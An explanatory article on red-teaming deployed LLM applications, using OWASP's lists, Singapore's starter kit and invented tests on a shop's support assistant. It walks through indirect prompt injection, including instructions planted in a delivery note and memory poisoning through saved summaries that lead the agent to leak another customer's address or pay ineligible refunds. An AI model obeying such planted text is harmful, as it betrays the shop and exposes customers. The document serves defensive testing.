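# Red-teaming deployed LLM applications: checklist-based and phased testing

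## What is tested when a deployed LLM application is red-teamed?

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, with the owner's permission. Security teams have long done this to networks and websites, and they now do it to LLM applications. An LLM application is software that combines a large language model (LLM), the kind of text generator behind ChatGPT, with prompts, data sources, tools and ordinary code. Examples include a bank's website chatbot and an email program that summarises messages. Once such software is deployed, strangers can send it text, and it has access to real data.

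The model is only one component of what testers attack. By October 2024, Microsoft's AI Red Team had worked on more than 100 products, some of them bare models and others systems that build a model into a copilot, a plugin or another feature. Based on that work, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) warns that attacks aimed at the model alone may not work on the finished product, and that testers who ignore the product's input filters, databases and cloud resources will probably miss flaws that an attacker could use. An application-layer flaw is a weakness that comes from how developers connect a model to data, tools, users and code. *LLM red teaming*, documentation from the testing-software company Promptfoo, lists several that appear only once the model is connected, including leaks of personal data from documents the application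 has fetched and unauthorised access through its databases.

A hypothetical shop runs a customer-support assistant that reads incoming email and the shop's help articles, looks up orders, issues refunds and sends replies. In the simplest version, no employee approves the individual steps. The assistant is an agent, meaning an LLM application that chooses and carries out actions through tools.

### The parts of an LLM application

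The **system prompt** is text that the developer writes and the application puts at the start of the model's input. In the support assistant, it might set the tone, limit refunds to purchases from the last 30 days, and forbid disclosing one customer's details to another.

**User input** is the request that starts the work. In a chatbot somebody types it; here a customer's email takes its place.

**Retrieved documents** are passages that the application searches for and adds alongside the request. Developers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The support assistant, for example, retrieves help articles.

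**Memory** is text that an application saves in one session and adds to the prompt in a later one, such as a note that a customer prefers replies in Spanish. A single malicious instruction saved this way can persist into later sessions, according to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a vendor's digest of security guidance.

**Tools** are functions in ordinary code that the model cannot run itself. The model outputs a structured request that names a function and its arguments. The application runs the function and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there.

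**Output handling** is what the application does with the model's text, such as parsing it as a tool request, displaying it on a web page or putting it in an email. The **surrounding code** handles logins, permission checks, database queries, spending limits and logs.

Suppose a customer emails a shop to say that her kettle arrived broken. The application assembles a prompt from the system prompt, her email and two help articles on returns. The model outputs a request to look up her order, and the code fetches the record and adds it to the prompt. The model then outputs a refund request, the code issues the refund, and the model writes a reply for the code to send. By then the prompt contains text from the developer, the customer, whoever last edited the help articles and the order database, which may include a delivery note that the customer typed at checkout. The model receives all of this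 text as one continuous sequence, although the shop fully trusts only the developer's part.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the user types it and indirect if it arrives in content that the application reads. The term dates from 2022. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), an early paper on the indirect form, included an attack on a simulated search assistant in which text in the middle of an encyclopedia article made the assistant run a search that retrieved a second set of instructions. In another demonstration, the instructions were in an image.

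An email from a customer can count as either direct or indirect prompt injection, since the customer is in a sense the user. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat a scammer's message to an email-summarising copilot as indirect. The support assistant's mail is indirect too, because a stranger wrote it and the application fetched it. The label matters less to a tester than who can write the text.

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that LLMs have no equivalent fix, because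 a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an older class of flaw in which a program with high privileges carries out a request for somebody who lacks them. In his view, filters that block known attack phrases help little because an attacker can reword the attack. This also makes testing difficult, since an application that resists one wording may fail against another.

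Vendors try to separate the parts of a prompt by wrapping each in tags that label its role, such as system, user or tool output. The model is supposed to give the system prompt priority over the user and treat tool output as information, never as instructions. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined models' internal activations to see whether this works. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then gave one model, gpt-oss-20b, a conversation about gardening with every line inside user tags. The style of the writing overrode the tags, and lines that resembled the model's own reasoning still registered as reasoning, at 85% on average, compared with 2%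 for user text.

The same measurement also tracked how often real attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion about roles to 70% where it found the most. The method requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders cannot repeat it on a closed commercial model. Still, it provides a measurable mechanism for David C's general argument and explains why a command on a web page can work merely by sounding like the user.

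### Jailbreaks and ordinary web flaws

A jailbreak, unlike prompt injection, targets the refusals that developers train into a model, for example its refusal to help make a weapon. It works on a bare model with no application around it. An attacker using prompt injection often asks for nothing the model would refuse. The shop's support assistant is supposed to issue refunds, and the attacker only needs it to issue the wrong one. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore does little to protect the shop from prompt injection.

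Sources disagree about how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. The software developer Willison (2024) complained that people use "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. In his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, injection requires an application that joins a developer's trusted text to someone else's untrusted text. OWASP, a community that publishes free security guidance, gave jailbreaking as another name for direct injection in an early entry, *LLM01*, but its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* classes jailbreaking as one form of injection. NIST, the US standards agency, also put jailbreaking under direct injection, which Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called a misclassification. Anyone who reads that an application "resisted prompt injection" should therefore check which attacks the testers ran.

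Promptfoo's documentation classifies as jailbreaking a case that is direct prompt injection by the definitions above. A user gave a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot a new objective and got it to agree to sell him a new Tahoe for one dollar. He overrode the dealer's instructions but had no safety refusal to defeat.

Red-teaming also tests for flaws that web developers knew about long before LLMs. Attackers exploit some of these through the model. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 105 studies, describes a banking chatbot that puts model output on the page without cleaning it, so an attacker can get the model to produce a script that runs in a customer's browser. This is cross-site scripting, and the usual remedy, encoding the output before display, still applies. Other flaws don't involve the model. Microsoft's team found an AI video service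 running an outdated version of FFmpeg, a video-processing component. Testers who only typed prompts would have missed this flaw, because exploiting it required a crafted video file, which could make the service send requests to internal resources that outsiders should never reach.

### One model, different risks

The harm a malicious email can do depends on the support assistant's tools, even when the model and the email stay the same. If the assistant only summarises mail for a clerk, the result is a misleading summary. If it can also look up orders and send replies, the attacker may get another customer's address. If it can also issue refunds, the attacker may get money. According to David C, the worst case is what would happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools.

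Ordinary code can limit the damage in that worst case. If the refund function itself checks that the order belongs to the sender and pays only to the original card, a hijacked model can do little with it. David C prefers such fixed safeguards to attempts at keeping malicious text out. He also endorses the rule that when a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's.

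Meta published a related test, the Agents Rule of Two, which Willison (2025) discusses in *Prompt injection*. Under this rule, until injections can be reliably detected and refused, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. The support assistant has all three. Willison likes the rule but objects that untrustworthy input plus the power to change things can do harm even without private data. Meta replied that "sensitive systems" covers any system that matters, which would include a refund tool.

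| | In the support assistant | What an attacker can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrusted input | Incoming email, including attachments | Anyone who knows the address can write instructions into it |
| Untrusted input | Help articles | Anyone who can edit a page, or post a comment that the application retrieves, can plant text for later |
| Untrusted input | Customer-written fields in order records | A delivery note comes back into the prompt as a tool result |
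| Consequential action | Looking up an order | Brings other customers' data into the prompt |
| Consequential action | Issuing a refund | Moves money |
| Consequential action | Sending a reply | Carries data out, or sends a fraudulent link from the shop's own address |

Singh and colleagues describe similar hypothetical scenarios. In one, a poisoned public support page makes an assistant add a malicious link to later answers. In another, hidden instructions on a web page lead an assistant to start a refund request through the user's logged-in session. In a third, an ordinary coding fault makes the order system return hidden fields such as session identifiers, and the assistant repeats them to anyone who asks for technical details.

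### Why a passed test can fail on the next run

A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the application usually picks one partly at random, so the same email can lead to a harmless reply on one run and a wrong refund on the next.

If an attack works with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an attack that works one time in ten, a single test misses it 90% of the time and ten tests miss it about 35% of the time. It takes 29 tests to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, and a real attacker can keep trying by sending more email.

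Automated testing at scale lets a team estimate how likely a failure is, which is one reason Bullwinkel and colleagues favour it. When they tested an image generator for gender bias, they sent each prompt 50 times. Attacks are usually measured by attack success rate (ASR), the share of either attempts or scenarios in which the attack reached its goal. The two rates can differ widely. If an attack succeeds on exactly one of ten attempts in every scenario, its ASR is 10% by attempt but 100% by scenario, provided one success is enough for a scenario to count.

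A red-team result applies to the application as it stood on the day of the test. The same test can give a different result later, either through randomness or because someone has edited a help article, the developer has rewritten the system prompt, or the vendor has updated the model.

### Ways of testing

Red teamers pursue an adversary's goal by any route the owner has permitted. Penetration testers look for exploitable weaknesses within an agreed scope, traditionally in networks and software, and their work overlaps heavily with red teaming when the target is an LLM application. Benchmarking runs a common set of inputs against many systems to compare their scores. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that red teaming takes far more human effort than benchmarking but can reveal kinds of harm that no existing dataset measures.

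Testers organise red teaming in different ways. Checklist-based testing works through risks or test cases chosen in advance, often starting from a published list such as the recently revised Top 10 for LLM Applications (OWASP, 2026). Phased testing proceeds in ordered stages, each using the findings of the one before. For example, a tester might establish which parts of an email reach the support assistant's model before writing any attack. Exploratory testing has no script. The tester sends an odd email, reads the reply and uses it to design the next test.

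## How does checklist-based testing work?

People who test LLM applications use "checklist" for two kinds of document. A risk list sets out what can go wrong, such as an application leaking sensitive information. For each risk, a test-case catalogue also specifies what to prepare, what to send, and which result counts as a failure.

A team that has only a risk list still has to design its own tests. If the list has an entry called "sensitive information disclosure", the people testing the shop's support assistant must decide whose information matters and whether one leaked surname counts as a failure.

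### The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications

OWASP published the first version of its risk list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, in 2023. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told the software-security company ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical at the time. Prompt injection seemed comparable to SQL injection, which careful developers could largely avoid, but he now considers prompt injection unavoidable.

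The 2025 edition came out in November 2024 and added two risks, system prompt leakage and weaknesses in the databases used for document search. Only three categories stayed the same from 2023, according to an unsigned web digest that is also called *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*. The current edition, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), came out in August 2026. It explains the risks and provides attack scenarios and mitigations.

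The ranks below come from Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of the new edition. The examples are hypothetical.

| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | Example in the support assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | A customer's email makes the model request a refund |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | A reply contains another customer's address |
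| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The refund tool accepts any order and any amount |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | The shop installs a model that somebody has tampered with |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Somebody corrupts the examples that the shop uses to train the model further |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | One email sets off hundreds of paid model calls |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | The model invents a returns policy and requests a refund under it |
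| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7, as system prompt leakage | A reply reveals the refund rules and the names of the tools |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | A planted help article turns up in searches on unrelated subjects |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | A staff web page runs a script that the model wrote |

Excessive agency means a model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job needs. Hidden context is the part of the prompt that users aren't supposed to see, including tool descriptions and any policy text the application retrieves. According to SC Media, OWASP advises assuming that users can discover this text, and therefore keeping passwords and other secrets out of it. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. Retrieval systems compare them to find relevant documents.

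Low-ranked entries still need testing. Improper output handling fell from fifth to last, yet OWASP widened it to cover programs that automatically fetch links in a model's output. If an attacker gets the model to put private data in such a link, the data leaks when the program fetches it, even if nobody clicks. Advait Patel, a security engineer, told ReversingLabs that the entry fell because everything above it had become more urgent. By Invicti's figures, unbounded consumption rose the most, by four places, although Invicti describes excessive agency's three-place rise as the biggest on the list.

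### How OWASP combined votes with incidents

Until 2026, OWASP ranked the risks on practitioners' judgment alone. For the new edition, it also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. It then built classifiers to sort the records into categories, and 6,639 records (86%) had enough detail for the classifiers to sort.

The practitioners' vote makes up three-quarters of the final ranking and the incident data one-quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders chose this split because a single noisy year of incidents could otherwise wrongly override practitioners' collective judgment, while a quarter of the weight is still enough to move an entry when the vote and the incident data differ widely.

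Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not make the top ten on incidents alone. An invented example shows how the weighting can still keep it first. If each risk is scored from 0 to 1 on the vote and again on incidents, a risk with a perfect vote and no incidents gets 0.75 overall, while a risk with a vote of 0.2 and a perfect incident score gets 0.4. Misinformation resembles the second risk. Practitioners placed it near the bottom, and although it ranked near the top on incidents, it rose only from ninth to seventh.

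OWASP attributes the low number of injection incidents to a "defense effect", in which teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. This is plausible, but the incident count can't confirm it, because the count would also be low if victims never noticed the injections or if companies fixed flaws in private applications without telling anyone. Wilson also believes that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that defences are keeping the numbers down. Prompt injection's first place is therefore best read as an expert judgment about the whole industry, not as a measure of how often injection happens or how likely a shop's own assistant is to fail.

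For excessive agency, the vote matches the incidents much more closely. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disputes the ranking. He argues that restricting an AI system's agency also limits its ability to find and close its own security gaps. His objection concerns how developers should build agents, but testers still need to know what a hijacked agent could do.

OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. According to Invicti, the LLM list covers a model used as a component of an application, while the agentic list covers a model that acts, with tools it can call and memory that persists between sessions. OWASP regards neither list as complete. The support assistant falls under both because it answers questions from help articles and also moves money.

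### The OWASP AI Testing Guide

OWASP published the first version of its test-case catalogue, the AI Testing Guide, in November 2025. It still classes the guide as an incubator project, its category for young projects. The guide divides its tests among four layers: the application, the model, the infrastructure that hosts them, and the data used for training and retrieval.

A December 2025 copy of OWASP's repository for the guide contains 32 test files, of which 14 are for the application, 7 for the model, 6 for the infrastructure and 5 for the data. *owasp-ai-testing*, a set of instructions by the developer mastepanoski that lets an AI agent carry out the tests, gives a total of 44, although the test numbers in the same document also add up to 32.

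The application tests start with direct prompt injection (AITG-APP-01) and indirect prompt injection (AITG-APP-02). Tests 03 to 07 look for leaks of sensitive data, leaks of users' inputs, unsafe outputs, agents that exceed their limits, and disclosure of the system prompt. Test 08 covers manipulated embeddings, and test 09 covers attempts to copy the model by querying it. The last five cover bias, hallucination, toxic output, over-reliance and explainability. They are included because the guide is meant to test whether people can trust a system, which is a broader question than whether an attacker can break it.

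A team testing the support assistant should also run the infrastructure and data tests, not just the application tests. The infrastructure tests include plugin boundary violations and misuse of capabilities, and one of the data tests covers data theft (exfiltration) while the system is running. These are relevant because the assistant can look up orders and send email.

In mastepanoski's summary, each test has an objective, an approach, observable indicators and remedies. The objective of AITG-APP-02 is to determine whether malicious content in outside sources, such as emails, documents and database records, can manipulate the system. The tester plants instructions in those sources, including places a human reader would overlook, such as metadata and hidden fields. Signs of failure include the system following the planted instructions or sending data out. Remedies include separating outside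 content from system instructions and reducing the privileges of any action that outside content can trigger.

One indicator in this summary, a change of behaviour after the system processes a poisoned source, is too loose to decide a pass or a fail. The support assistant should behave differently when an email changes, so the tester needs to specify which change would be wrong. The *Master Test Case Library*, a smaller catalogue in an individual's online guide, has columns for the input, the expected behaviour and the pass criteria. It describes its inputs as generic and advises testers to adapt them to the application's own system prompt, tool names and data formats.

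### Singapore's starter kit

Testers still have to decide how good a result has to be, since the risks and test inputs don't determine this. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives this question more attention in its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines that draws on a pilot in which more than 30 companies tested real applications. The kit covers five risks: hallucination, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and vulnerability to adversarial prompts, which include both direct and indirect prompt injection.

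A team using the kit first chooses the relevant risks and sets a threshold for each, then runs the tests and compares the results with the thresholds. IMDA rejects a universal pass mark because applications differ too much. A medical diagnosis application, for example, must be more accurate than one for general customer enquiries. Each organisation must therefore set its own thresholds, and setting them before testing makes it harder to explain away a bad result.

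IMDA also separates output testing from component testing. In output testing, the tester treats the whole application as a black box and judges its output. In component testing, the tester examines parts such as input filters, the system prompt and document retrieval, particularly when the output is disappointing. For the support assistant, an output test could reveal that a customer's address had leaked, and component tests could then show which safeguard failed.

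The kit points to BIPIA, a public benchmark from Microsoft, for indirect injection, but IMDA cautions that such benchmarks may not work unchanged on a finished application. Testers may have to borrow the attack techniques and write their own inputs. IMDA does not recommend any public benchmark for data leakage, since the data an application could leak is specific to that application.

The kit has a narrower scope than OWASP's guide. IMDA wrote it mainly for testing before deployment, and for applications that generate text, such as question-answering and summarising systems. It doesn't cover agents, which IMDA has left for later versions. The shop could use the kit to test the assistant's answers, but would need other tests for the refund tool.

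### An indirect-injection test on the support assistant

A team could turn AITG-APP-02 into a test of the support assistant as follows. The set-up and the results are invented.

1. **Prepare a copy.** With the shop's permission, the team builds a copy of the application with two fictional customers, Ana and Ben, a fake payment service and full logging. Ben's address includes a made-up street name that appears nowhere else.
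2. **Define failure.** The assistant fails if the street name appears in any message to Ana, or if the payment service receives a refund request for an ineligible order. These conditions match the impacts that Microsoft (2025) describes for indirect injection, which range from theft of the user's data to unintended actions with the user's credentials.
3. **Run a control.** Ana emails about a broken kettle, and the delivery note in her order is harmless. The assistant should look up her order and reply correctly. If it can't do this, the team won't be able to tell an injection from an ordinary malfunction.
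4. **Plant the instruction.** The tester changes only the delivery note. The new note asks the assistant to look up Ben's order and include his address in its reply to Ana.
5. **Repeat.** The tester runs the same input 30 times, each in a fresh session, because the model's output varies. The team then plants the instruction in the email body, an attachment and a help article, and runs each of these 30 times too.
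6. **Collect the evidence.** For every run the team keeps the input, the model's response, the tool requests and the resulting actions. This is the evidence recommended by Srivastava, in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, a security vendor's handbook, for an injection that makes an agent call a tool without authorisation.

Suppose the instruction never works when placed in the email body, the attachment or the help article, but makes the model request Ben's record in six of the 30 runs when placed in the delivery note. The application returns the record each time. An output filter blocks the reply in three of those runs, and Ana receives Ben's address in the other three.

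The assistant fails because the team had decided that no leak was acceptable. Its attack success rate is 2.5% by attempt (three out of 120) and 25% by scenario (one entry point out of four). The three blocked replies don't meet the definition of failure, but they belong in the report because the model followed the planted instruction twice as often as the leaked addresses alone would suggest, and the shop relies on a filter to catch the result.

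The shop then changes the lookup function to return only orders belonging to the customer who sent the email. On the retest, the model still requests Ben's record in some runs, but the code blocks the request every time. The application now passes, although an attacker can still fool the model. OWASP's project leaders recommend this kind of design, in which nothing critical breaks when the model is fooled. Srivastava advises testers to rerun the original test after a fix and then try related attacks that might bypass the fix.

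If an attack placed in the email body fails in all 30 runs, the team still can't confidently rule out a success rate of several per cent for that wording, and it has learned very little about other wordings.

### Criticisms and replies

Critics of the OWASP Top 10 most often point out that an awareness list is not a test plan. Srivastava likewise advises using the Top 10 to set priorities and the Testing Guide to run tests. Choosing tests from a catalogue still takes judgment, so Srivastava recommends that testers first ask who can interact with the system, what data it can reach and what actions it can take, and only then choose the tests that apply. A team that skips this step may test whether the model can be copied, even though the shop probably rents it from a vendor, and overlook the delivery note.

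Users of any checklist can also forget its limits. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, guidance from another OWASP project, deliberately leaves out conventional security testing. Srivastava likewise warns that the Testing Guide doesn't replace an ordinary penetration test of the web application. A team could tick every AI item and still miss an outdated component like the one Microsoft's red team found in a video service.

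Lists also lag behind attackers. Twenty-one months passed between the 2025 edition of the Top 10 and its successor. In *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, Meiri (2026) describes attackers who question an assistant about its tools, permissions and rules, then use the answers to design an attack. His team at the internet company Akamai had studied this across more than 170 real assistants, and he says the new hidden context entry formalises a risk the team had already identified. Akamai is about to offer customers a detector for such probing, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, but his account of the order of events is believable.

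The lag matters less for broad categories than for specific tests. A new way of phrasing an injection is still prompt injection, so the risk list stays valid, but a saved test input may become outdated much sooner. The *Master Test Case Library* sensibly tells users to add new cases as techniques emerge, but someone has to discover those techniques first, and a checklist of known attacks helps little with that.

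The most serious objection to checklists is that passing an item creates false confidence. Srivastava concedes that a system can pass specific tests and still have unknown risks. Maccherone goes further, arguing that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because the agent generates it anew on every run, whereas traditional software is fixed and people can review it and sign it off.

His argument is strong for tests of the model but much weaker for tests of the code around it. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that makes login software, told ReversingLabs that permissions can be deterministic even when the model is probabilistic. If the lookup function correctly blocks access to other customers' orders, it will keep doing so until somebody changes the code or its configuration, whatever input the model sends. A tick beside "the lookup function checks who owns the order" is therefore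 much stronger evidence than a tick beside "the model ignored the planted instruction". Checklists that present both as a simple pass would show this difference if they also recorded the number of runs, the entry points and the wordings.

Repeatability is the best argument for checklists. Srivastava recommends retesting whenever the model or the system prompt changes, and regularly even when nothing has changed. A team with saved test cases can do this with little effort. It can also compare new results with old ones, which is difficult if a different tester improvised different attacks each time. The comparison still requires repeated runs, because a change from one success to none may be due to chance.

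Results are harder to compare between applications. IMDA values public benchmarks partly because they provide a common reference point, but only where they represent the application's actual context. Adapting a test to the shop's tools makes it more relevant to the shop but less useful for comparison with others. If two shops each write their own delivery-note test, and one fails 3% of the time and the other 6%, they can't conclude much from the difference.

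A checklist also gives testers and developers a shared vocabulary. When a report classifies a flaw as LLM01, the developer can look up the risk, its usual attack scenarios and its mitigations. The 2026 edition also has an appendix that maps the ten risks to nine outside frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A risk number is ambiguous without the edition's year, because LLM07, for example, means system prompt leakage in the 2025 edition and misinformation in the 2026 edition.

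Checklists may also help people who aren't specialists. Practical DevSecOps, a training company, lists developers, product owners, risk officers and quality-assurance staff among the Testing Guide's intended readers, alongside red teamers. A beginner could plausibly learn from AITG-APP-02 that emails and database records are worth testing, but the list of intended readers isn't evidence that beginners find more flaws with the guide than without it. Srivastava thinks automated tools can catch some known attack patterns, while poisoned retrieval and abuse of business rules generally need manual testing and an analysis of how somebody might attack the system. If so, a beginner with a checklist will have the most trouble with flaws like the one in the delivery note.

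## How does phased testing work?

A tester who has never seen the support assistant has no reason to suspect the delivery note field, so phased testing has a separate stage for finding such fields.

Guides to red teaming use "phase" to mean a step in one engagement, such as scoping or reporting; a layer of the system, such as the model or the code around it, which testers examine in turn; or a point in the product's life, such as the week before launch, when somebody repeats the testing. A company that says it has "completed every phase" may mean any of these. In each case, the testing is phased only if the findings from one stage change the next. A team that writes 200 attacks in January, runs them unchanged in February and reports in March is doing checklist-based testing, even though it works in steps.

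### The steps of one engagement

An engagement is a single red-teaming job, from getting permission to writing the report. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's communications regulator, divides it into four steps. OWASP AI Exchange lists eight, and the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) has three. All three documents cover roughly the same work.

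| | Ofcom | OWASP AI Exchange | Japan AI Safety Institute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the attack | Plan the exercise: team, objectives, scenarios | Define objectives and scope; understand the system; identify threats | Planning and preparation |
| The attack | Run the evaluation | Develop attack scenarios; execute the tests | Planning and conducting attacks |
| After the attack | Analyse the results; act on them | Assess risks; prioritise and mitigate them; validate the fixes | Reporting and developing improvement plans |

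The Japanese guide first appeared in September 2024. For version 1.10, published in March 2025, the Japan AI Safety Institute red-teamed an application that retrieves documents, then recorded each step and the results as a worked example of the guide's list of steps.

The accounts differ most in how much testers must learn about the system before they attack it. Ofcom wrote about harmful content, such as a chatbot that shows children material promoting eating disorders. Its testers prepare by studying the harm, including past incidents and the language that people at risk use. Because the output itself is the harm, they have less need to map tools and permissions. For agents, the AI Exchange asks testers to list every tool, data source and entry point for outside text, and to mark where trusted parts of the system meet untrusted ones. This is threat modelling, which means working out who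 could attack a system, how and why. In the shop, testers are most likely to find the delivery note during this step.

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) also includes reconnaissance, but focuses it on the model. It suggests finding out how many transformer layers (stacked processing stages) the model has, which would be of little use to a company that uses a vendor's model. The guide's separate list of 11 practical activities better reflects how testers spend their time. Seven of them come after the attacks, including correcting the report, deciding what to do about each risk and retesting the fixes.

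Testers can also change the plan during the attack step based on what they find. In Ofcom's example, testers notice early that asking for a story produces more harmful output than asking directly, so they can spend the remaining time on that technique.

The same notes on procedure lead to different decisions about what to fix. An expert told Ofcom that firms are less likely to act on a weakness that takes more than 20 exchanges to reach, because ordinary users don't behave that way. That rule is reasonable for accidental harm but poor for theft, since a thief will send that many messages. The AI Exchange tells testers to assume that attackers already know the attack, and not to dismiss a rare outcome if its consequences are serious.

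### One engagement on the support assistant

Suppose the shop has fixed its order lookup and now wants a wider test. The details and results here are invented.

The owner worries most about refund fraud, so the shop and the testers agree to count any refund that breaks the shop's rules as a failure. They also put the scope in writing. The testers may attack a copy of the application like the one in the earlier test, but not the model vendor's servers.

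For reconnaissance, the testers put a different nonsense word in each field that a customer can fill in. These are the email's subject line and body, an attachment's file name and the delivery note. The testers then search the logs to see which words reach the model. All four do, and the word from the email body appears again the next day in the prompt for an unrelated email from the same customer. This happens because the application saves a one-sentence summary of every conversation and adds it to later prompts. The developers had left this feature off the diagram they gave the testers.

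The testers update their threat model by asking who can write to each field and what a hijacked model could do. They put the saved summary at the top of the list because a customer can influence it, it looks like the shop's own record, and it remains after the email that produced it is gone.

Before attacking, the testers check how the assistant behaves in normal use, as the AI Exchange recommends. The assistant refunds a ten-day-old order, as it should. When a customer politely asks for a refund on a 60-day-old order, it refuses in all 30 runs.

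The AI Exchange also advises testing the checks on tool calls separately from the model, by sending requests directly to the code that is supposed to check them. The testers send the refund function five requests that it should reject:

- a refund on another customer's order
- an amount above the purchase price
- a second refund on the same order
- payment to a different card
- a refund on an order from 60 days ago.

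The function rejects the first four and pays the last. The developers had put the 30-day limit only in the system prompt, so nothing but the model was enforcing it. An attacker who can hijack the model can get past the limit.

Before this finding, the team had planned to spend most of its time trying to make the model refund other people's orders. The function blocks those refunds even when the model calls it, so the testers keep only a few such attempts, to confirm that the model's calls go through the same check. They spend the time saved on late refunds.

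The testers begin with a single email containing an instruction to ignore the 30-day limit, and this attack fails in all 30 runs. They then try a pair of emails sent over two days. The first contains an instruction that makes the model record a late refund in its saved summary as approved by staff. On the second day, the same customer asks for the refund in an ordinary email. The fake payment service pays in nine of 30 runs of this sequence. When the testers repeat it with a harmless first email, the service never pays.

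The successful attack depended on both earlier findings. The testers learned about the summary through reconnaissance, and the direct test of the refund function gave them more reason to concentrate on the 30-day limit. If they had only run a fixed list of single-email attacks, they could have recorded 30 passes and missed the problem.

The report gives the steps to reproduce the attack, its success rate of nine in 30, and the exact versions of the model, prompt and tools. It also states that nobody tested the help articles or any language other than English. The AI Exchange counts such gaps in coverage as findings, so they belong in the report. The testers recommend enforcing the 30-day limit in the refund function and keeping customers' claims out of the saved summaries.

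The shop changes the refund function first. On the retest, the model still requests the late refund in 8 of 30 runs, but the function rejects every request. The loss has stopped, but a false record could matter again once somebody gives the model another tool.

### The layers of the system

OWASP's guide divides the system into four parts and calls each one a phase.

**Model evaluation** tests the model by itself for bias, toxic output, weak refusals and leaks of training data. It also checks the model's origins, including whether anyone tampered with the model or its data before delivery. A company that rents a model can test its behaviour but has to rely on the vendor for much of the rest.

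The guide names five deliverables for this part: a vulnerability report, an assessment of robustness, an evaluation of the model's built-in defences, a risk assessment, and an analysis of ethics and bias. It also explains how later testers can use the results to turn successful attacks into test cases, prioritise the most serious weaknesses, and check whether an attack on the bare model still works on the finished system. For example, if the model obeys planted instructions more often when they resemble its own reasoning, the testers would send the support assistant an email written in that style.

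**Implementation testing** examines the controls around the model, such as restrictions in the system prompt, content filters and the database of retrieved documents. In this example, it would check whether the email filter catches the disguised instruction. Any version that gets through is worth trying against the rest of the system.

**System evaluation**, which OWASP's web page calls infrastructure assessment, covers the other deployed components and how the model interacts with them. Here the testers would find out what the surviving instruction can make the refund and lookup functions do. They would also look for ordinary flaws in servers, software libraries and the process for installing updates.

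**Runtime analysis** examines what happens when people, business processes and other AI systems use the application. If the shop required a clerk to approve large refunds, testers would check whether the clerk examined each request or just accepted the assistant's recommendation. The AI Exchange suggests testing human reviewers with false urgency, confusing information and enough requests to tire them.

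The guide uses the example of image links that send private data out of the application to show why several layers of defense are useful. Controls on the model's output make such links less likely, and code that sanitizes URLs can stop the leak even if the model produces one. Testing both layers shows whether a weakness in the model is also a danger in the product.

OWASP argues that this arrangement finds many problems early and lets testers focus their later work. That is plausible, but the guide supports it with reasoning and examples, not measurements. Starting with the model is also risky because attacks on a bare model may be irrelevant to the finished application, as Microsoft's red team warned. To address this, OWASP asks testers to reproduce model-level findings in the real system. It also accepts that some tests don't need the model. For example, a tester can check a content filter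 more efficiently with handwritten examples than by getting a model to produce forbidden text.

OWASP numbers the four parts but doesn't expect teams to carry them out together or in sequence. The guide also contains a checklist for each part. The model checklist has 68 tasks under eight headings, including evaluating unknown vulnerabilities, which no team could complete. Authorisation tests appear in the implementation, system and runtime checklists, so three groups of testers could repeat one another's work, or each could assume that another group had done it.

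A team could complete all four checklists without any result affecting the next test. The guide describes its contents as a concise list of techniques and leaves fuller methods to later publications, so the team has to work out how most of the parts connect.

### Agents and retrieved documents

The AI Exchange recommends the *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* as the main method for exercises on agents. It produced the guide with the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association. OWASP's guide summarises an unfinished document of the same title, whose tests fall into 12 categories, including attacks on an agent's permissions, goals, memory and knowledge sources.

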